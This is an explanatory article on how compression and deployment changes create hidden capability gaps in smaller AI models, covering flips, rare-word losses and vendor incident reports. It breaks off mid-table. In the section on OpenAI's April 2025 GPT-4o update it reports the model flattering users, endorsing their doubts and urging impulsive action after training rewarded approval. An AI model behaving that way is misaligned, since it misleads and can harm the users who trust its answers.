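# How domain experts find capability gaps in smaller deployed AI models

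## What is a smaller deployed model, and what counts as a capability gap?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the text so far using its weights, or parameters. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text. Models with more weights are generally more capable, but they take more memory and usually more computation per token. Companies, hospitals and individuals therefore often run a smaller model, which here means one used in place of a larger one to save money, time or memory. The larger or uncompressed model they compare it with is called the reference model.

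"Smaller" is a relative term. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 compressed models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, all of which ran on modest graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters. It is small only compared with its sibling Inkling, which has more than three times as many, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

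A capability gap is a kind of task that the smaller model cannot do but that the reference model can do or the job requires. These two standards can give different results. A clinic that uses a model only to sort incoming mail does not need it to do hard mathematics, even if the reference model can. If both models fail at something the clinic needs, comparing them will not reveal the gap.

### Four routes to a smaller model, and the reasons for taking them

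The simplest way to make a smaller model is to train one with fewer weights from the start. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it learns to imitate them. Pruning removes weights, or whole components such as layers, from a trained model. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16.

These routes to a smaller model can be combined. *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, reports that Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta released as a small model, takes up 2 GB at 16 bits per weight and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the same step reduces the size from 140 GB to 35 GB. The uncompressed version is too big for a single 80 GB data-centre card, but the 4-bit version fits on one. Quantization tends to do less harm than heavy pruning. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison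 on six models of 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters in which 4-bit quantization reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while removing three quarters of the weights reduced it by up to 48%.

Cost is the reason vendors advertise most. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a fortieth of the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku is also the fastest model in the current line-up, and Anthropic recommends it for high-volume, latency-sensitive work such as classification, extraction and routing. The overview does not give Haiku's parameter count or describe how Anthropic made it, so a customer cannot tell from it which of the four routes the company took.

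Other vendors position their low-cost models in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* documentation describes a model for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads". In a guide for developers, OpenAI compares Luna with the older GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of searches for obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for a total of $33.27, and Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33. The comparison is good evidence on price, but because Luna comes from a newer generation than GPT-5.5, it doesn't show how far Luna trails the larger models of its own generation. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 Luna. The newest entrant is Meta's Muse Ember, announced on November 9, 2026 at Haiku's starting prices. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Meta intends larger models to do complex planning and Ember to do repetitive execution.

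All of these run on a vendor's or cloud provider's machines, so an organisation that is not allowed to send its data outside, or that has to work offline, cannot use them. It needs a model whose weights it can download. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes new models that companies can run on their own servers, and names the accounting firm EY among those already tuning Nvidia's models for financial documents. The organisation's hardware then limits how large a model it can run, and quantization is usually how it makes a model fit.

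People may run a quantized model without having chosen one. Singh and colleagues point out that the standard download command in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, fetches a 4-bit build of several well-known models. They also counted over 200,000 builds in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They know of no standard model card (the information sheet published with a model) that lists benchmark results for the quantized builds alongside the original's. So the published scores often come from a different file than the one people run.

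### Quantization by hand

The simplest version of quantization needs only division and rounding. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the rule for N bits:

scale = largest absolute weight / (2^(N−1) − 1)

At 4 bits the divisor is 2³ − 1 = 7. If four weights are 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. The program divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, the program multiplies the stored number by the scale to get a weight back.

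| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The smallest weight is now 0. If all four inputs equal 1, the weighted sum is 0.55 with the original weights and 0.50 with the restored ones. The four weights took 64 bits before and now take 16, plus the space for the scale, which is why Marchisio and colleagues call the saving at 4 bits "almost" fourfold.

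One unusually large weight increases the rounding errors of the weights that share its scale. Replacing 0.70 with 2.10 raises the scale to 0.30, so both 0.12 and 0.04 round to zero. Practical methods therefore use a separate scale for each small group of weights, commonly 128 of them, and some also protect the weights that matter most to the output. The number of bits affects the errors even more. With the original four weights and 8 bits, the scale is about 0.0055 and no error exceeds 0.003. With 2 bits, the only integers available are −1, 0 and 1, and three of the four weights round to zero. Real 2-bit formats are less crude. The one that Singh and colleagues tested averages about 2.6 bits per weight because it gives the more sensitive parts of the model more precision.

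Errors of this kind occur in billions of weights and slightly shift the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. If two tokens were close in probability, the model may now pick the other one, but if one was far ahead, the choice stays the same. On a test item, a different token can cause an answer flip, a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Gap, regression and ordinary variation

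Someone who gets a bad answer from a smaller model sees the answer but not its cause. The cause can vary, and the remedy depends on it.

A smaller model's failure may reflect a gap that was there from the start. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line coding tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports these figures, which are Anthropic's own. Anthropic also recommends its larger models for complex coding of this sort. A team that moves such work from Sonnet to Haiku can expect more failures from the first day, even though nothing in Haiku has broken.

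Gaps are sometimes harder to see from a score. Inkling Small scores 40 and Inkling 41 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The smaller model does better on several coding and reasoning tests but worse on factual knowledge and on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. A buyer who needs a model for looking up facts would learn little from the one-point difference.

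A regression is a loss of quality after a change to a deployed model or to the software around it. Singh and colleagues provide a clear example, though from a laboratory test and not a deployed model. They asked a small open model, Granite-4.0-H-1B, to define the rare word "dirge". The 16-bit version correctly defined it as a mournful song. The 2-bit version's answer was that "dirge" is not a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". If a publisher had switched from the 16-bit version to the 2-bit one to save memory, its editors would have seen a task that worked last week now fail. In daily use the cause may be harder to find, because a vendor can change a hosted model, or an engineer can change the instructions sent with each request, without the user knowing.

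Answers can also differ between runs of an unchanged model, because most systems pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates. When Singh and colleagues had the 2-bit Granite build write sentences containing "dirge", it misused the word differently in two runs. In one, people "take a dirge through Europe", as if the word meant a trip, and in the other, a doctor prescribed a dirge for a patient's health. Researchers usually deal with this variation by repeating runs. Marchisio and colleagues averaged most of their automatic scores over five runs, and switched the randomness off for multiple-choice questions.

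A user can also begin to tell the cases apart by repeating a request. If the model fails two times out of ten, it can do the task but does it unreliably. That may still be a problem for the job, and if the reference model never fails on the same request, the difference between the two failure rates is worth recording as a gap. If the model fails all ten times and the previous version of the system succeeds, the system has regressed. If the previous version also failed and the reference model succeeds, the gap already existed. The labels can overlap, since a regression also leaves a gap: the 2-bit Granite build now lacks a capability that its 16-bit reference has. A single word is weak evidence about a kind of task, which is why Singh and colleagues tested 429 words.

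### What automatic tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Lee and colleagues used 13 datasets, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), IFEval (following instructions) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). For a multiple-choice test, the score is the share of answers that match the key. Translation benchmarks such as FLORES, which Marchisio and colleagues used, score the model's translation by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. A benchmark result applies to a hospital's or a law firm's work only as far as that work resembles the benchmark's tasks.

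Perplexity requires no questions at all. The tester runs the model over a stretch of existing text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Engineers like the measure because it takes little compute and even small amounts of damage change it. But it averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text are common words, so losing rare words may barely change it. Singh and colleagues found two 2-bit builds whose perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles had risen by similar amounts, 44.7% and 47.6%. The build with the smaller rise had lost 3.6% of its rare-word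 definitions, and the other had lost 43.6%.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Marchisio and colleagues gave GPT-4 an instruction with one answer from the original model and one from the quantized model, in random order, and had it choose the better answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the quantized model. Researchers use LLM judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because the judges can grade free text, which has no answer key. But a win rate reflects the preferences of another model, which can be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge sometimes accepted wrong answers as correct. These scores also don't show whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. That requires separate measures of calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of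 the time) and discrimination (whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones).

### Who counts as a domain expert

A domain expert is someone qualified in the work the model is used for, such as a physician for clinical summaries, a professional translator for translated contracts, or a maintainer of the software for code changes. The qualification has to fit the task, so a cardiologist reviewing a model's tax advice does not count as a domain expert.

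Studies of model quality often rely on people who are not domain experts. Crowd workers do small paid tasks through an online platform, following written instructions, and usually need no training in the subject. Native speakers can judge whether a text is natural and clear, and whether it seems to answer the request. Marchisio and colleagues hired native-level speakers of the test languages who were also fluent in English to rate paired answers on a five-point scale and state a preference. Ordinary users see the most output, and see it in real work, but they often ask the model because they do not know the answer.

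Suppose a model writes a discharge letter in good French but gives the wrong interval between doses of a drug. A native speaker may find nothing to correct, a crowd worker with a checklist for clarity and tone may give it full marks, and the patient may follow it. A pharmacist would probably notice the error. One person can hold several of these roles, and a physician who uses a model every day is both a user and a domain expert. But noticing problems between appointments is different from an expert review, in which she would judge a planned set of outputs, including ones she had no reason to suspect.

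## What does a model lose when it is made smaller, and why do average scores hide it?

A benchmark score is an average over many items, so it can stay almost level while a smaller model behaves quite differently from its reference model. Newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, or the losses can fall on a kind of item that makes up little of the test. Nearly all the evidence for both effects comes from automatic tests of quantized and pruned models. Researchers checked some outputs by hand, but domain experts did not.

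### Answers that change in both directions

Suppose a reference model and a smaller model answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Smaller model right | Smaller model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 640 | 60 |
| Reference model wrong | 50 | 250 |

The reference model scores 70% and the smaller one 69%, but 110 answers have flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. A user whose work depended on some of the 60 lost answers gets no benefit from 50 new right answers to other questions.

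Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured the effect of compression by introducing a count of flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models in six ways and ran them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the 16-bit originals', yet five of the six methods flipped many answers, up to 13.6%. The sixth, which stored the weights at 8 bits and left the model's intermediate values at 16, flipped hardly any. Including answers that moved from one wrong option to another would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%.

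Harder tests had more flips. With one 4-bit method, 8 to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical common sense. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics where the model has to write out several steps, 12 to 30% flipped. Pruning also caused flips that accuracy scores mostly hid. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its MMLU accuracy barely changed, while flips rose almost in a straight line.

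It is surprising that quantization turns about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance using the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Quantization mostly changes answers with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantizing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

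At these rates, if a model starts with 630 right answers out of 1,000, about 32 of them turn wrong, and about 49 of the 370 wrong answers change to another option. If a third of those 49 landed on the right option by chance, 16 would become right and the score would fall by 1.5 points. Dutta and colleagues found that the share was usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If the share is one half, 24 answers become right and the score falls by 0.7 points. The newly right answers offset enough of the newly wrong ones to make the drop look negligible.

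Perplexity has the same weakness. Take a model that gives two successive correct tokens a probability of 0.25 each. If compression raises one probability to 0.5 and lowers the other to 0.125, the product of the two is unchanged and so is the perplexity, although the model has become much worse at predicting one of the tokens. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the distance between the two models. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

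D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the probability the reference model gives token x, and Q(x) is the probability the smaller model gives it. If the reference model gives two tokens 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.02 whether the smaller model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6. Since the divergence is never negative, shifts in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. On MMLU, ranking the compressed models by divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Flips are easier to explain to a buyer, though, and counting them requires only the marked answers.

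### When a change is also a loss

A flip count shows that a model has changed, but to tell whether it got worse, one has to count the flips in each direction. If compression did no net harm, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the example above, 60 of the 110 flips went from right to wrong. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 110 tosses about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of harm. Suppose instead that only ten answers had flipped, all from right to wrong. The score would again have fallen by one point, but a fair coin gives ten heads in ten tosses only about once in a thousand times, so the evidence of harm would be much stronger even though the model had changed far less.

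This is the reasoning behind McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). Most papers on compression report only the accuracy of the original and compressed models. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point drop looks like noise in both examples. Comparing the two models' answers question by question removes most of that noise. In one of the paper's cases, an optimized model lost 0.79% accuracy across several datasets. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.0000169, meaning a result this lopsided would be very unlikely if the optimization had done no harm.

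Some flips have nothing to do with compression. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, with the usual randomness in picking tokens. On 9 of the 40, one run was right and the other wrong. In an earlier check, Kaplan ran the same model on two different machines with the randomness switched off, and the outputs still diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order. Multiple-choice scoring compares the probabilities of the options without a random draw, so this variation matters less for most of the figures from Dutta and colleagues than it would for free text. Still, a tester needs to know how often the reference model's results differ between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of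 small decision models, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips in excess of those caused by restarts, different batches and different serving software.

Flips also occur in tests that don't measure accuracy. According to Singh and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 social bias datasets and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. The full-precision model's most uncertain responses flipped three to eleven times as often as its certain ones, which fits the explanation from margins. Models with 14 billion parameters were no more stable than those with half a billion on these bias tests, but Dutta and colleagues found that larger models typically flipped less on knowledge and reasoning tests.

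Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough when the job closely matches the benchmark. A company that only sorts messages into categories, and for which every mistake is equally serious, could reasonably ignore flips that cancel out in the score. But most jobs involve free text. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips wrote significantly worse answers than the originals, according to both their own reading and a GPT-4 judge. This shows that flips are a useful warning sign, though part of the evidence comes from an LLM judge.

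### Losses that fall on rare material

An average can also stay high without any gains to offset the losses, if the losses are concentrated in a small part of the test. Suppose 2% of the items are of some rare kind, and compression makes the model fail half of them. The overall score drops by only one point, but a user who works mainly with that kind of item will find that the model now fails on about half of their work.

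According to Singh and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues (2019) pruned and quantized image-recognition models and found that accuracy stayed comparable, but the compressed models diverged considerably from the originals on a narrow set of underrepresented examples. Singh and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language, using 429 rare English words such as "recondite" and "gasconade". Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the words, and the researchers used word-frequency data and dictionaries to confirm that they were rare and real. The researchers tested each of their 27 models at several levels of quantization, in most cases down to the 2-bit format.

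Each model did two tasks for every word. In the first, it had to write three sentences on a given topic that included the word, and it passed if the word appeared. In the second, it had to define the word in one sentence, and a program compared the definition with a list of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases. Because such a program rejects some correct paraphrases, two LLM judges also graded all 98,409 definitions. The losses measured by the program and by the main judge differed by 2.5 points on average. One of the authors checked 65 definitions against three dictionaries and agreed with the main judge on 62.

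The results for five of the models, at 16 bits and then at 2 bits, look like this:

| Model | Parameters | Runs that included the word | Words defined correctly | Relative loss of definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 billion | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% | 66.6% |
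| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% | 3.6% |

All eight models under 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their definitions at the lowest precision available, which was 3 bits for the smallest of them. From about 3 billion parameters up, losses were mostly small. The exceptions were a 3.8-billion-parameter model that lost 43% and three 2-bit builds of models with 3.1 to 3.8 billion parameters, which stopped working altogether. Those three builds were official downloads, with no warning on the download page.

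Granite is the clearest case of a loss that a reader would not notice. Its 2-bit build used the requested word in its sentences nearly as often as before, but it got wrong 179 words that it had previously defined correctly. It gained only 21, which offset little of the loss. The build would still have passed a test that checked only whether the text was fluent and contained the requested word.

Each of the eight small models also had to define 100 common words, as a check on whether rare-word definitions were lost only because defining a word is harder than repeating it. All eight lost more of the rare-word definitions than the common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. LFM2-700M lost 41.8% of its rare-word definitions and showed no significant change on common words. Rarity also mattered within the rare list, where LFM2-1.2B lost 51% of the definitions it had previously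 got right among the rarest third of the words and 21% among the least rare third.

Losses were smaller at 4 bits. The common 4-bit variant, Q4_K_M, showed no significant loss in any of the 27 models with at least 1 billion parameters. A build of Llama-3.2-1B from another provider lost 5%, and three of the models lost 3 to 6% with a more aggressive 4-bit variant. Below 1 billion parameters, two of the three models lost 8 to 19% at 4 bits. A buyer therefore has to test the exact file, because files with the same model name and number of bits can lose different amounts.

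Perplexity rose almost equally in the 2-bit builds of Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, so it would not have distinguished the safe builds from the damaged ones. Across nine series of builds, however, its rise had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions, and in the one collapsed build where the researchers measured it, perplexity jumped from 9 to 21,797. It can identify a broken build and roughly rank builds by damage, but there is no threshold below which definitions are safe.

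### Is rarity the right explanation?

Singh and colleagues think that a model stores rare words with less redundancy because they appeared less often in training, so rounding errors destroy them sooner. This is their interpretation, and they did not inspect the weights. They also cite a result that points the other way. Wu and colleagues (2026) applied eleven compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular people, places and things than on questions about obscure ones. Wu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, not by how often a word occurs in text, and their models were of a size at which rare words also survived. Both findings can therefore be true, but a tester cannot assume that common cases are safe.

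Translation offers another look at the question. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on 55 languages. They scored the output with COMET, an automatic metric that can compare systems within one language but not scores across languages. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B translating from English, with GGUF quantization:

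| Language | 16-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| French | 80.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Polish | 78.6 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| Bengali | 76.1 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 | 56.4 | 40.6 |
| Zulu | 42.0 | 40.6 | 37.7 |

At 4 bits, the differences are small in every language. At 2 bits, Japanese and French lose little, while Bengali and Malayalam fall by more than 16 points. Marie and Fujita conclude that the worse a model originally was at a language, the more its performance in that language drops. Zulu doesn't quite fit this pattern, since it started lowest but lost only 4.3 points. The model may have had little ability in Zulu to lose, and COMET can give misleadingly high scores to text that isn't a translation. The damage may also be larger than a metric like COMET shows, as Marchisio and colleagues found when they asked human raters.

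The original model's weaknesses explain more of these results than rarity does. They account for the language results, the uncertain answers that flipped in the bias tests, and the small margins behind wrong answers on MMLU. They don't explain the finding on popular facts, and Kaplan found that losses also differ by subject. An organisation can't use these findings to predict which of its own tasks will suffer.

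### Compressed models on a company's own tasks

Benchmarks differ from real work, and few studies use a company's own tasks. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) report one in *Prune, Don't Merge*, from the web-hosting company Hostinger, where they both work. They compressed two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each model had about 30 billion parameters and used only about 3 billion for any one token, but the graphics card must hold all of them in memory, so removing some of the networks saves memory. The researchers removed 25% or 50% of the networks, either by deleting them or by merging them into the ones they kept, and then ran each version on 2,000 examples of five tasks, in 17 to 35 languages.

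Deleting a quarter of the Qwen3 model's networks lowered its pass rate at sorting shop products into categories by 1.0 point, a change too small to be statistically significant. The drop was small because losses and gains mostly cancelled out. About 96 products (4.8%) went from pass to fail, and about 76 (3.8%) went from fail to pass. Only 78% of the categories matched those of the original model, so for at least another 13% of the products, the model chose a different category but the LLM judge's verdict stayed the same. A shop owner might well notice that similar products had changed category, even where both categories were defensible.

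The models failed worst when they had to write something longer. One task was to write an email template in HTML, the code of web pages, and put it inside JSON, a strict data format that other programs can read. Any template that broke a hard requirement scored zero, for example if the JSON was invalid or the layout did not fit a phone screen. These zeros accounted for about 90 to 95% of each significant drop in score. Templates that met every requirement were nearly as good as before, scoring 76.5 out of 100 with half the networks deleted, against 79.2 originally. But in that version 35.1% of the layouts overflowed a narrow screen, up from 10.0%. The number of answers that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit rose from 6 to 102 in 2,000, and to 215 when the researchers merged half the networks. That last model produced twice as many tokens as the original on the task, which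 reduces the savings from compressing it.

Another task asked for a short description of a web domain. The instructions, written in English, said to open with "This domain is" translated into the customer's language. Compressed models increasingly started the opening in English and then switched languages, producing mixtures such as "This dominio es". With a quarter of the networks merged, the pass rate fell from 98.2% to 97.7% on English descriptions and from 92.6% to 55.1% on those in other languages, so testing only in English would have missed the larger loss.

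Scores sometimes rose for reasons that had little to do with ability. Deleting a quarter of the Qwen3 model's networks raised its score by 3.9 points on a task that involved finding a brand name in a customer's text. The original model had answered "no brand" too often, and the compressed versions did so less. Every test example contained a brand, so giving that answer less often could only help. About a quarter of real requests contain no brand, and on those the same change could lead the model to invent one. Under the company's original scoring rules for email templates, the same compressed model scored 51.3, compared with 26.1 for the original model. The original model often left out an outer HTML tag, and the rules gave zero for that. After Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed two requirements, including the one for that tag, the original model scored 70.2 and the compressed model 71.1.

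The study is limited because the researchers made each compressed version only once, the data are private, and an LLM judge scored two of the tasks and part of a third. No customer or web designer reviewed the output. The format failures don't depend on anyone's taste, though, because a program can verify that JSON is invalid, and the next program in the chain will fail on it. On academic benchmarks, deletion and merging had scored within about a point of each other for the same Qwen3 model. On Hostinger's two writing tasks, however, the version with a quarter of its networks deleted kept 93.6% of the original's quality, while the merged version kept 62.5%.

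### Imitating the style of a larger model

Distillation could produce a different kind of gap, because the smaller model learns from what the larger one writes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT. But more targeted automatic tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training answers did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's manner of answering without its factual accuracy. The crowd workers missed this, which is a reason not to rely on general impressions from raters who do not know the subject.

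Those models are now old, and the result concerns an attempt to copy a general assistant from a limited set of answers, so it does not measure what a current distilled model lacks. The studies of rare words and flips do not measure this either. Singh and colleagues left out models distilled to reason step by step because the reasoning text could have interfered with the scoring of both tasks.

### A quantized large model or an uncompressed small one?

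An organisation with a fixed amount of memory often has a choice between a larger model at 4 bits and a smaller one at 16. Lee and colleagues compared the two options across models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that the quantized larger model usually wins. One of their examples is Llama 2. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion model, and of the 13-billion model before and after 4-bit quantization with a method called AWQ:

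| Test | 7B, 16-bit (14 GB) | 13B, 16-bit (26 GB) | 13B, 4-bit (6.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.2 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.9 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.9 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 47.2 | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 72.1 | 75.3 | 74.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding falsehoods) | 45.3 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
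| IFEval (following instructions) | 35.3 | 37.5 | 33.3 |

The larger model, quantized to 4 bits, takes less than half the memory of the smaller one and beats it on five of these seven tests. Lee and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to quantization. The instruction-following scores support this, since the larger model was ahead before quantization and behind afterwards. But on TruthfulQA, the larger model already trailed at 16 bits, and quantization widened the gap by only 0.3 points.

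Instruction following is also the main weakness of the largest compressed models. Lee and colleagues tested two 4-bit versions of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The versions averaged 81.8 and 82.2 on the first group of six tests, but scored 72.9 and 47.5 on IFEval. Both IFEval scores were below the 75.5 of the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model. A company that chose between the two versions by the first average could have picked the one that fails to follow many more of its instructions.

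The comparison favours quantization more clearly for small devices. At 4 bits with AWQ, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 takes up 1.5 GB, while the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter model takes up 2 GB. The quantized 3-billion model still scores higher on all twelve tests, including instruction following. Quantizing the 1-billion model is much riskier. Its GSM8K score fell from 33.4 to 8.0 with GPTQ, another 4-bit method. But Singh and colleagues found that the same model could define as many rare words in Ollama's 4-bit build as it could before quantization.

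## What do people who use a model every day notice that tests miss?

Automatic tests find a loss only if someone has chosen to measure it, but people who work with a model all day may notice other losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on three such cases, and each report explains why the company's own tests did not catch the problem. Most of the models were large, and the companies had changed the training, the serving software, a setting or the instructions, but had not compressed the models. The cases are therefore evidence about how people discover regressions, not about what a compressed model loses.

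### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the kind of answer that users mark with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

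Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time talking with each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and launched the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

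By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block a launch if qualitative signals are bad, even when the A/B tests look good.

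The testers in this case were experts in how the model should behave, not in medicine or law. OpenAI also describes only one occasion when their unease was justified. It does not say how often testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out to be fine, so a company can't judge from this case how much weight to give such a feeling.

### Anthropic's serving bugs, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software and hardware that run the models.

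One was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

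The other two bugs began in late August. A faulty configuration made Sonnet 4 and two Opus models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. New code for choosing the next token also triggered an old compiler fault that sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, the only smaller model known to have been affected in these cases.

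Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The fault may also have affected too few requests to noticeably change a score. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, about four questions in a benchmark of 500 are affected. Even if the model gets all four wrong as a result, its score falls by less than one point, which is within the standard error of about two points for a score of 70%. But a user whose whole conversation is on the wrong server may see the fault in every reply. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on the live system, where a routing error can affect them.

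Anthropic also could not at first tell the complaints apart from the normal variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. They reversed the faulty configuration on September 2. On September 4 they began to correct the routing and removed the token-selection code from Haiku 3.5. They removed that code from Opus 3 only on September 12, after they noticed user reports that fitted the same bug. The routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16, six weeks after the error began.

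### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them this time to causes in the product around the model. In the table below, reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers.

| Change | In place | Anthropic's tests beforehand | Effect |
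|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much less waiting | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
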